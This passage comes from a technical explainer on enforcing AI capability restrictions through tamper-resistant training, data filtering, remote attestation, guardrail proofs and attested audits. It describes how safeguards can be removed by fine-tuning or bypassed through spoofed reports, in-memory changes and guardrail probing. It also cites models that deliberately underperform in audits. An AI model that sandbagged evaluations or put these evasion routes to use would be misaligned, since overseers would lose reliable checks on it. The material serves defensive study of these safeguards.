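where *L*(*p*₁) is the model's error at the permitted level of pruning and *L*(*p*₂) is its error at a forbidden level. The first term keeps the permitted version accurate. The second pushes the forbidden version's error towards a high target, *ε*, and *λ* sets how much this matters. On a task with 100 categories, one locked model was 76% accurate in its permitted form and about 1% accurate after 25% pruning.

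Some of the soft locks did not work. A lock meant to separate two 8-bit number formats cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points in the permitted format, and by only 6 or 7 points more in the forbidden one. Further training restored most of the lost accuracy for some pruning locks but not for others. An unauthorised user can also imitate the missing hardware feature in software, but this is slower. On a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, it roughly doubled the time to process a prompt, from 584 to 1,098 milliseconds.

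Clifford and colleagues designed their locks against a thief who has the weights but not the authorised hardware. They exclude attackers with physical access to that hardware, and they warn that none of the mechanisms provides security by itself. A hard lock could therefore help if a burglar stole the appliance's disk, but it would do little against the hospital, which owns the authorised chip. Driver updates and ageing hardware can also change a fingerprint and lock out the rightful owner.

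### Training the restriction into the weights

A restriction built into the weights goes wherever the weights go, but enough fine-tuning may remove it. An early 
result seemed encouraging. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated tampering. It reported safeguards that attackers could not remove even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights.

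Later tests were much less encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) against nine kinds of tampering, with many settings for each. Five of the models had published defences, including TAR. The study scored the tampered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. It counted only tampering that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%, because a compliant model is not much use to an attacker if it has lost the relevant knowledge.

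For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to about 0.18, even before any tampering. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also show how a weak test can make a defence look good. They tuned one defence, Booster, against a deliberately weakened attack, and it cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 with every defence in that experiment. A claim that a safeguard survives a certain number of steps therefore means little unless someone has seriously tried to find the most damaging steps.

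The defences in TamperBench mostly teach a model to refuse but leave the knowledge in its weights. Filtering the training data is meant to keep that knowledge out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged any document that contained at least two listed terms. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

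The filtered models answered questions about the removed subject poorly, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. This would matter if the hospital fine-tuned the appliance's model on its own records, because it might accidentally remove a restriction added after training.

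But the attack, though larger than those in earlier studies, took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which is little for a well-funded attacker. The tests also measured factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. A safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of such material helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about biological threats and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

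Filtering suits the biology restriction better than it suits some others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A developer could filter out much of virology, but it is much less clear which documents to remove to stop a model from deceiving people.

More recent work removes smaller pieces of material from the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared several kinds of filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, attackers needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the knowledge if individual medical tokens had been removed than if unlearning had been used. However, larger models needed less fine-tuning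 to restore it, relative to the computation used to train them.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training models against the unwanted subject while the models were still learning everything else. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed in fine-tuning to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

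| Method | Tokens needed, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens needed, 1.03-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression raised the requirement about threefold in the small model and twentyfold in the large one. If that trend continued, developers of much larger models would benefit. But Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, tested a single subject, and stopped at about a billion parameters. Also, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training text.

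The results also show that a model's low scores on a subject are a poor guide to its tamper resistance. At 521 million parameters, the unlearned model did worse on medical questions than the suppressed one, but it recovered after only 0.16 million tokens, compared with 1.58 million for the suppressed model. Testing only the original models would therefore have favored the weaker protection.

The table uses a different measure from *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of further training, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with questions about facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of those papers long before it learns their contents. The studies also differed in model size and subject, so neither figure is a reliable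 general estimate of how long filtering lasts.

Other researchers are trying to make weights hard to train. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes inserting extra layers that preserve a model's behaviour but make later training take more steps. The method slows training on all data, so it would also hinder legitimate fine-tuning, such as by a hospital. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) reports that a locked model learned more slowly and less well. Its lowest error score after fine-tuning was 2.51, compared with 2.37 for the unlocked model. This is a real handicap, but an attacker might accept it.

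On this evidence, a developer should expect training to make a restriction harder to remove, and filtering and suppression to resist removal better than trained refusals, but none of these methods justifies treating stolen weights as safe.

### When an unlocked model catches up

A lock also loses value when someone releases an equally capable model without one, because people who want unfiltered answers can use that model instead of attacking the appliance. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to its *Open-weight models* page.

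The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones varies by subject. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months on its own cyber tests, using an open-weight model released in June. Neither organisation's figures establish the lag for biology. An open-weight model can match a closed one in general ability and still lack particular knowledge, especially if its developer filtered the training data.

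The hospital may keep its appliance for years. If its model was among the best available when it was installed, and the lag in biology is close to these estimates, the biology filter will be most useful in its first few months. After that, people outside the hospital may be able to download an equally capable model. The seal and the write counter would still let the hospital and the developer rely on the restrictions they had agreed on, but would do less and less to keep the knowledge from spreading.

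## How a machine proves what software it is running

Sealing stops the appliance from opening its weights under the wrong software, but it doesn't show anyone outside the hospital what software is running. The developer and any hospital that rents the cloud service need evidence they can check remotely. Remote attestation provides this evidence. The machine sends a signed report of its measurements to a remote verifier, which compares them with the values that approved software would produce.

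The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It defines who does what and leaves the message formats to others. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it for information, so it is not formally a standard.

### Attester, verifier, relying party

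The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence. To do this, it needs an endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch that the hardware can measure and sign reliably, and a reference value provider to supply the measurements expected from approved software. The relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision, such as whether to send patient records or release a key.

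| Role | In the appliance | In the cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The hospital's server | The operator's server |
| Verifier | A checking service run by the developer | An auditor, or the hospital's own software |
| Relying party | The developer's key server | The hospital |
| Endorser | The chip maker | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | The developer | The developer |

One organisation can fill several roles, but if the operator is also the only verifier of its own servers, the hospital again has to rely on the operator's promise.

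RFC 9334 describes two ways to get a verifier's result to the parties that rely on it. In the passport model, the machine gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence from the machine and forwards it to the verifier, which returns a result. The passport model saves work because a result can be reused, but the machine may have changed since the verifier issued it. The background-check model gives more parties access to the raw evidence, which can be sensitive. For example, RFC 9334 notes that an attacker who knows a device has weak firmware can aim an attack better.

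### One changed file

The measurement chain is the same one sealing uses, in which each new value is a hash of the old value and the next component. Intel's TDX is a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. The Linux kernel documentation (2025) lists one TDX register for the virtual machine's initial contents and four more that software can extend while the machine runs. According to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, these four start at zero and follow the same rule, using a standard hash function, SHA384.

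Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can remove a measurement from similar registers in the TPM, a security chip found in many computers, because the calculation that records it is one-way. A weakened filter therefore cannot erase the record that the machine loaded it.

A toy version with three-digit numbers shows how a change to one file affects later values. The machine adds a file by writing its three-digit hash after the current value, dividing the resulting number by 997 and keeping the remainder as the new value. After the start-up program, the value is 412. The operating system's hash is 275, so the machine divides 412,275 by 997 and gets a new value of 514. If an administrator raises the threshold at which the biology filter blocks a request, the filter file's hash changes from 638 to 921.

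| File, in loading order | Hash of the file | Value with the approved filter | Value with the weakened filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up program | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 275 | 514 | 514 |
| Biology filter | 638 or 921 | 186 | 469 |
| Restriction file | 190 | 748 | 600 |

The restriction file is the same in both columns, but the final value is 600 instead of 748. The toy rule is easy to cheat, because loading a file with the hash 338 after the weakened filter would bring the value back to 748. With SHA384, nobody knows a practical way to find such a file.

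A wrong final value does not show which file changed, so the machine also sends a log of the hashes it added. As the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* explains, the verifier uses the register to validate the log. If the administrator edits the log to show the old filter, recomputing the chain gives 748, which does not match the 600 in the register. An accurate log gives 600 and shows that the filter changed.

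Nothing measures the first program in the chain, which is usually stored in read-only memory. The verifier accepts it because the manufacturer vouches for it, so it is part of the root of trust.

### The challenge and the signed report

For the appliance, one round of attestation goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends the appliance a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
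2. The appliance's protected hardware puts the nonce and the register values in a report. It signs the report with an attestation key that ordinary software cannot read.
3. The appliance sends back the report, the log and a chain of certificates.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates.
5. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. It compares the measurements with its reference values.
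7. It sends the result to the relying party, which decides what to do.

Each check prevents a different trick. The signature stops the hospital from falsely writing 748 in the report. The nonce stops it from saving an accurate report on Monday, weakening the filter on Tuesday and sending Monday's report again. The comparison stops a genuine report of unapproved software from passing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) uses the same three checks in a design for funding agencies that want to prove which model and scoring rules they applied to a proposal.

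A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. The verifier already has the chip maker's top-level public key, called a trust anchor. The maker uses the matching private key to certify a lower key, which may certify another, until the chain reaches the attestation key. The verifier checks the signature on each certificate and whether any certificate has been revoked.

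A valid chain shows that the report came from a genuine chip, but not, by itself, that the chip is in the appliance the developer sold. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit its own laptops to its network, but not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The developer has the same problem and could solve it by recording each appliance's public key before shipping. The factory also has to be secure, because anyone who copies attestation keys there, or gets the maker to certify a key of their own, can sign any measurements they like.

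### Adding the AI processor

Most of the appliance's computation happens on a GPU, a processor that Nvidia developed for graphics and now sells for AI. A report from the main processor alone would leave out the GPU, and anyone who tapped the connection between the two might read the weights as they passed. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, introduced commercially with the H100 generation of GPUs, brings the GPU inside the protected area and encrypts that connection.

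According to Nvidia, each of its Blackwell GPUs has a private signing key that the company fuses into the silicon at manufacture and never exposes to software, firmware or the host computer. This key is the foundation of the GPU's attestation chain. Nvidia's attestation service checks the GPU's report, together with measurements from the main processor's trusted execution environment (Intel's or AMD's), against a manifest of known good values. In RFC 9334's terms, the server is a composite device, meaning that its trustworthiness depends on evidence from several parts.

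The verifier needs both parts of the evidence. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU's confidential mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. That virtual machine holds the code and data before they go to the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine therefore also defeats the GPU's protection. In the appliance, the program that passes each request to the biology filter would normally run on the main processor. If somebody deleted that program's call to the filter, the GPU's report could still show nothing wrong.

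Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of this system from outside, because Nvidia publishes only a high-level description and most of the relevant code is closed. They added monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers, intercepted messages to the GPU and compared what they saw with the company's patents. They established that the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret at start-up and derive from it the keys that protect later traffic. They could not determine for certain which of two internal processors produces the attestation report, because Nvidia named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They consider this harmless, since both processors are inside the trusted area. Still, a verifier that accepts an Nvidia report has to trust Nvidia for a good deal.

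### No key until the check passes

A report alone only tells the developer that the filter has changed. To keep a machine with a changed filter from decrypting the weights, the developer can withhold the key until the check succeeds. Birkholz and colleagues include this among their use cases, giving the example of a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine learning model from attackers, who may include its own customers. Nvidia describes the same order, in which the verifier checks the evidence before the protected virtual machine receives secrets such as the model's decryption key.

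The developer would ship the appliance with encrypted weights but without the key to decrypt them. At each start, the protected virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, and the hardware includes the public key in the signed report. If the evidence passes, the developer's server encrypts the weights' decryption key with that public key and sends it back. Only the virtual machine that produced the report has the private key needed to decrypt it. With the weakened filter, the final value is 600, so the server sends nothing and the appliance has no usable model.

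Unlike sealing, which gives a similar result without a network connection, this method lets the developer change which software it approves. The developer can approve an update by adding a reference value and retire an old version by deleting one, without blowing a fuse or resealing anything. An appliance that is already running keeps its key until it restarts, and perhaps longer if someone has copied the key.

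The hospital may find this arrangement hard to accept, because a machine it bought will not start if the developer's server is offline or the developer goes out of business. The developer could also withhold the key over a billing dispute.

### What the protection costs

Published estimates of the slowdown range from less than 1% to 87%, mainly because of differences in software. Nvidia's figures are near the low end. The company advertises performance of "up to 98%" of normal, based on a model with 397 billion parameters running on its B300 GPUs. In its table, throughput (tokens produced per second) falls by 1.0% to 3.6% with long prompts and by 2.0% to 7.5% with shorter ones. The table omits the delay before the first token, although Nvidia lists it among its measurements.

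Asad and Grunseid (2026) obtained similar results outside Nvidia in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the technology succeeds, but they tested carefully, running each workload on the same server with the protection on and off. A large model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four B200 GPUs and about 3% on eight. On a single GPU, however, unmodified serving software lost 34% to 39%, and they cite developers' reports of 40% to 87% losses for other models under heavy load. With patches from Nvidia and others, a different model lost around 1% in most tests.

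They traced the large loss to the way the main processor controls the GPU. Every command it sends takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One common program sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Unpatched software can also leave the GPU idle while each new token travels back to the main processor.

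Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduces performance, and software cannot eliminate the loss. The effect is greatest while the system reads the prompt, so the loss is proportionally larger for short answers. In one set of tests, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Training on eight GPUs took 11% to 13% longer in two configurations and 24% longer in a third, which used a lower-precision number format.

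*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a less favourable result. The researchers, from Mozilla's Anonym, rented a cloud server with one H100, an older GPU. With protection on, the average delay before the first token rose by 21.8% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 27.8% for one with 30 billion. Throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5% respectively. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential figure.) The larger model also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 without protection.

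Wang and colleagues did not investigate whether the loss came from the older GPU, the software or both. They suggest that operators of similar systems start by reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity. A hospital with well-configured software on a recent GPU could expect to lose much less, but one that installed the wrong version of the software might lose a third or more of its machine's output.

None of these studies timed the attestation check. Nvidia notes that the check adds nothing to individual requests, since it usually happens once at start-up. But loading the model is slower with protection. Asad and Grunseid measured one transfer rate to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. At those speeds, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of 2.

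### When the report is genuine

Even if every chip works as its maker intended, measurements taken at start-up cannot reveal later changes to the software in memory. The nonce proves that the hardware signed the report recently, but the measurements in the report still date from start-up. If an intruder alters the filter in memory at noon, a report signed at 5 p.m. can still contain the approved value. Repeating the check would catch a machine that had restarted with different software, but not this intruder. The runtime registers can record files that the machine loads later, but only if the running software measures them.

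Regular restarts would limit how long such a change could last. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog, a timer that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. They present it as a defence against malware that stops a device from restarting to install updates. A developer might prefer to force the appliance to restart every night, which would remove an intruder's changes from memory unless they were also saved to disk.

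The verifier also has to know that the report comes from the machine it is connected to. Suppose the hospital owns two appliances and weakens the filter on one of them. When a challenge arrives for the altered machine, the hospital could pass the nonce to the unaltered one and return that machine's report. The signature, nonce and measurements would all be correct. Including the connection's public key in the signed report prevents this, because only the machine that made the report can then use the connection. Key release as described above already includes this protection.

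Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, apply the remedy to routers, which pass requests from AI agents to model providers and can normally read everything in them. In their design, called AEGIS, a small program inside a TEE handles the readable text. The customer's software checks a report that includes a nonce and the program's connection key, and sends the request only if the check succeeds. Xie and colleagues criticise earlier attested gateways for leaving the check until after the customer has sent the data, when a failed check can no longer protect it.

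A matching hash identifies a file but doesn't show that the file does what it should. The developer's reference value of 748 could belong to a filter with a hidden exception for certain customers. To check for this, someone has to read the source code, the human-readable version of the program, and confirm that compiling it produces a file with that hash. Compiling the same source twice often produces different files, because the result may include the time of the build or depend on the compiler's version. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who follows the same build instructions gets an identical file. An auditor can then inspect the source, build it and compare the hash with the one in the report.

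Inspecting code is much easier when the program is small. The part of AEGIS that users must trust has 851 lines of code. Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. This is encouraging for short programs, but it is weak evidence about the far larger software that runs a language model. Outsiders also can't inspect and rebuild Nvidia's closed firmware.

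Model weights are even harder to verify, because no source code explains what they will do, and repeating the training would be expensive and might not give an identical result. The biology filter is itself a model, so attestation can show only that the appliance loaded the version an auditor tested. The auditor's tests have to measure how well that version recognises dangerous requests. Bicakci makes the same distinction for grant applications, where attestation can prove which model scored a proposal but not that the score was fair.

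Finally, someone has to do the check and act on the result. Xie and colleagues count the customer's verifier as part of the code that must be correct, since a faulty one could accept anything. Few users could write their own. A draft format for reference values, listed in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* in early 2026, is based on the view that it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence, and that a verifier normally does it for them. The relying party then has to trust the verifier and whoever controls its list of acceptable values.

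Key release makes the check hard to skip in the appliance, because the model cannot start without the developer's approval. In the cloud service, nothing similar stops the hospital from skipping the check. If a researcher opens the service in a browser that doesn't request a report, the session works the same whether the filter is on or off.

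## Proving that a particular restriction is in force

An attestation report can be valid even if the approved files restrict nothing. Suppose the appliance loads the correct biology filter, but the program that handles requests sends it only the researcher's question, not the model's draft answer. Every measurement would match, but harmful answers could still get through.

To show that a capability is restricted, a verifier needs more than proof that the filter's code is loaded. It also needs evidence that the filter ran on a particular answer, and test results that provably come from testing that same filter.

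### Tying an answer to a guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address operators who advertise a guardrail and then don't run it. Their system is for AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools. Operators usually want to keep an agent's instructions secret, so the system makes only the guardrail public:

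1. The operator starts an open-source wrapper program inside a TEE. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and the hardware measures both.
2. The wrapper loads the operator's private agent, which the hardware does not measure.
3. The wrapper passes each request to the agent and applies the guardrail to the agent's work.
4. The wrapper hashes the request and the response together. The TEE signs a report that contains this hash and the wrapper's measurement.
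5. The user works out the expected measurement from the public source code, hashes their own copy of the request and response, and compares both values with the report.

Ordinary attestation lacks the hash in step 4, so an operator could take a valid report from a guarded machine and attach it to an answer from an unguarded one.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves TEE. They simulated three kinds of tampering.

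| Tampering | What the user's check found | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a line of the guardrail's code | Wrong measurement | 10 of 10 |
| Changing a byte of the signed report | Invalid signature | 100 of 100 |
| Changing the response after the report was signed | Wrong hash | 100 of 100 |

These results show little more than that the software works as designed. Any change to a file changes its hash, so even one undetected change would have meant a bug. None of the tests involved an attacker who tried to bypass the guardrail without changing the measured files.

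The guardrail and the agent took 25% to 38% longer inside the TEE. In one test, the average time to generate a response rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Producing the signed report added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost only $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month, but that was 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, mainly because this TEE has to hold the whole system in memory.

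The guardrail's accuracy is a bigger problem than its cost. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Its recall was 0.54, so it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe items. Its precision was 0.59, so about 41 of every 100 items it flagged were harmless. A user who received one of the missed items would still receive a valid proof that the guardrail had run.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest operator can test answers against a private copy until it finds a harmful one that passes. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. They warn that a proof of guardrail "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

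The unmeasured agent in step 2 is another weakness. If it can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail after the hardware has measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest letting operators load only text instructions in this step. The hospital could then tell the appliance's model how to format its reports but could not install its own software alongside the filter.

In the tests, Llama Guard also ran on an outside service that the wrapper called. The measurement therefore covered the code that called the classifier but not the classifier's weights, so the user had to trust the service to run the model it advertised. The appliance avoids this problem if its biology filter runs inside the TEE.

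### Tying a test result to a model

A user who knows that a filter ran still needs to know how good it is. An auditor can test it and publish a score, but the user then has to trust that the operator is running the version the auditor tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) links the score to the model by the model's hash.

In one system, the developer sends encrypted weights to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and scoring code. Neither can read the other's material. The TEE runs the test, signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code, and publishes the statement in a public log.

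When the model goes into service, a trusted execution environment (TEE) fetches the audit statement, hashes the model it has received, and stops if the hash differs from the one in the statement. With each answer, it returns a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A user who gets a harmful answer can take this signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Keeping the audit questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train the model to pass.

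Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The trusted execution environment had no GPU, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight and ran it on CPUs. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Compressed model in the TEE | Uncompressed model on a GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.84 tokens per second | 202 tokens per second |
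| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a GPU. They give the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between an ordinary processor without a TEE and a GPU. Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU, and they expected a GPU with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to about five times. The later measurements on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs suggest that a well-configured system could do much better.

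In one prototype auditing system, if a model is too large for the auditor's trusted execution environment (TEE), the auditor can test a compressed copy while the operator serves the original. A signed statement proves that the copy was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Their accuracy differed by 7.5 percentage points, although the two set-ups also allowed different lengths of text. Regulators should be cautious about accepting a compressed model's score as evidence about a restriction in the full model.

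The audit also has to cover the right files. A hash of the model's weights does not cover a separate biology filter, so the auditor would have to test the model, the filter and the restriction file together. A developer that updated the restriction file every week would need a new audit every week. Jin and colleagues say their approach has an advantage here, because an operator can adopt a guardrail that others have already tested and does not have to repeat a full audit.

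Even a perfect score would not prove that the filter blocks every dangerous request. Suppose the auditor sends the appliance 500 dangerous requests and the filter blocks all of them. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than about 0.6% of such requests (roughly 3 ÷ 500). That estimate assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, but someone trying to get past the filter will look for ones that don't.

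A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is not conclusive either. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. If a model did this during an attested audit, the TEE would sign the misleading score and attach it to every later answer.

Their prototype relies on Amazon, which makes the TEE. They suggest repeating the audit on several companies' hardware, so each user can choose which company to trust. This would make the score more credible but also put the weights and test questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose them.

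### Devices that should run only authorised models

A developer may also want to stop a device owner from replacing the model. If the hospital could delete the appliance's model and install an unfiltered one, a proof about the original would be of little use. AttestLLM, Zhang and colleagues' system for checking a model from inside a phone-sized TEE, is meant to block unauthorised models. Its assumed attacker is a third party, such as a reseller, who obtains the device and replaces the model the maker installed.

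Before selling the device, the maker slightly adjusts the model's layers to add a watermark. When a layer processes certain secret inputs, its output can be decoded with a secret key into a known pattern of bits. On the device, a timer inside the TEE regularly starts a check. The TEE receives copies of a few randomly chosen layers, feeds them the secret inputs, and reads the patterns. If even one bit is wrong, the TEE stops the model and resets the device. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking every 50 tokens for sensitive uses and every 200 to 500 tokens for ordinary conversation.

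Checking a few layers is much faster than checking all of them, but an altered layer may escape. The probability that an attacker evades every check is

*P* = [C(*L* − *t*, *k*) ÷ C(*L*, *k*)]ʳ

where *L* is the number of layers, *t* is the number that the attacker has altered, *k* is the number in each sample, and *r* is the number of checks. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is therefore the share of possible samples that contain no altered layer.

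Suppose a model has 32 layers, an attacker alters 4, and each check samples 4. Of the 35,960 possible samples, 20,475 contain only unaltered layers, so the attacker has a chance of about 0.57 of passing one check and 0.57¹⁰ ≈ 0.004 of passing ten. If the attacker alters just one layer, the chances are 0.875 for one check and about 0.26 for ten.

The single-layer attacker's chance of passing would fall below 1% only after 35 checks. By then, the model would have written 1,750 tokens if checked every 50 tokens, or 17,500 if checked every 500. A dangerous answer could be much shorter. Sampling eight layers instead of four would reduce the chance of passing ten checks from 0.26 to 0.056, but would require about twice as much checking.

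The system is much stronger against the swapped models that worried Zhang and colleagues, because every layer of a different model should fail. The formula may be too optimistic for small edits, because it assumes that an altered layer always fails when the TEE samples it. An edit that barely affects the secret inputs might leave the watermark readable. To catch such edits, the system also monitors the parts of memory that hold the model and stops it if they change.

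That monitoring depends on the operating system to report where the model is, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system is trustworthy. That assumption may be reasonable for a reseller who only swaps files, but it is a poor one for the hospital, whose administrators would normally control the operating system on a machine they own. They could keep the genuine model in memory for the TEE to inspect and use a different one to write the answers. Zhang and colleagues consider this attack, but their defence relies on information that a hostile operating system could falsify.

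The developer could withhold administrator access from the hospital and use secure boot so that the appliance starts only the developer's operating system. A flaw in that operating system would then be enough to defeat the check. Running the whole model inside the TEE removes the check's dependence on the operating system, at least on data-centre hardware with enough protected memory. In either case, a watermark in the main model does not show that the biology filter is running.

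### Signed receipts for single answers

Jin and colleagues attach evidence to an answer differently from Schnabl and colleagues. Tsyrulnikov (2026) proposes a common format in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*. It is an internet draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF. The draft is marked as a work in progress and expires in January 2027, so its details may change or it may be abandoned.

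At start-up, software inside the TEE creates a signing key, and the hardware includes the matching public key in its attestation report. The software uses the signing key to sign a receipt, usually smaller than a kilobyte, for each answer. Unlike in the guardrail system, the hardware doesn't have to produce a new report each time. Some fields in a receipt are much better evidence than others.

| Field | How someone could check it |
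|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and response | Hash their own copies |
| Hash of the model's files | Compare it with the hash of a known model |
| Measurements of the software | Compare them with the hardware's signed report and with approved values |
| Time of the answer | No independent check, because the time comes from the software's own clock |
| Version of the policy in force | No independent check, because the operator chooses the label |

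The policy version is the field closest to a capability restriction, but it proves nothing by itself. An operator could switch off the biology filter and still issue receipts labelled with the strict policy. The measurements are useful evidence only if somebody has examined the measured software and confirmed that it always applies the filter. Tsyrulnikov notes that an IETF working group removed a similar field, in which a device rated its own security, because such a rating proves nothing.

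The model's hash identifies the files that the software reports using, but does not by itself prove that the software loaded them. The request and response hashes do not prove that the model generated the response. On both points, the verifier again has to rely on the measured software to behave correctly. The hardware's report usually dates from start-up and covers only the main processor. The draft forbids anyone from presenting a receipt as evidence that a GPU's protection was on.

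A collection of valid receipts may be incomplete. If an operator sends some customers unfiltered answers without receipts, an auditor who reads the remaining receipts will find nothing wrong. The receipts are numbered, but the numbering starts again whenever the software restarts. A public log could prove when an operator submitted a receipt, but not that the operator had submitted all of its receipts. A hospital using the cloud service can protect itself by rejecting any answer that arrives without a receipt, but this doesn't help a regulator who wants to know what the operator sends to everyone else.

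*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) extends attestation to more of what a system does, so that people who do not trust one another can use a model on private data. In one example, Alice has a confidential medical note, and Bob wants to know only whether the symptoms are consistent with a particular heart condition. The model runs inside a TEE, and signed attestations let both Alice and Bob verify what it did with the note and the question.

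Duddu and He found that a TEE was not enough to protect the note, because the model could still reveal private details in its answers. They therefore trained the model not to repeat sensitive text and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that appears to reveal it. They report that leakage was negligible and that performance on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points.

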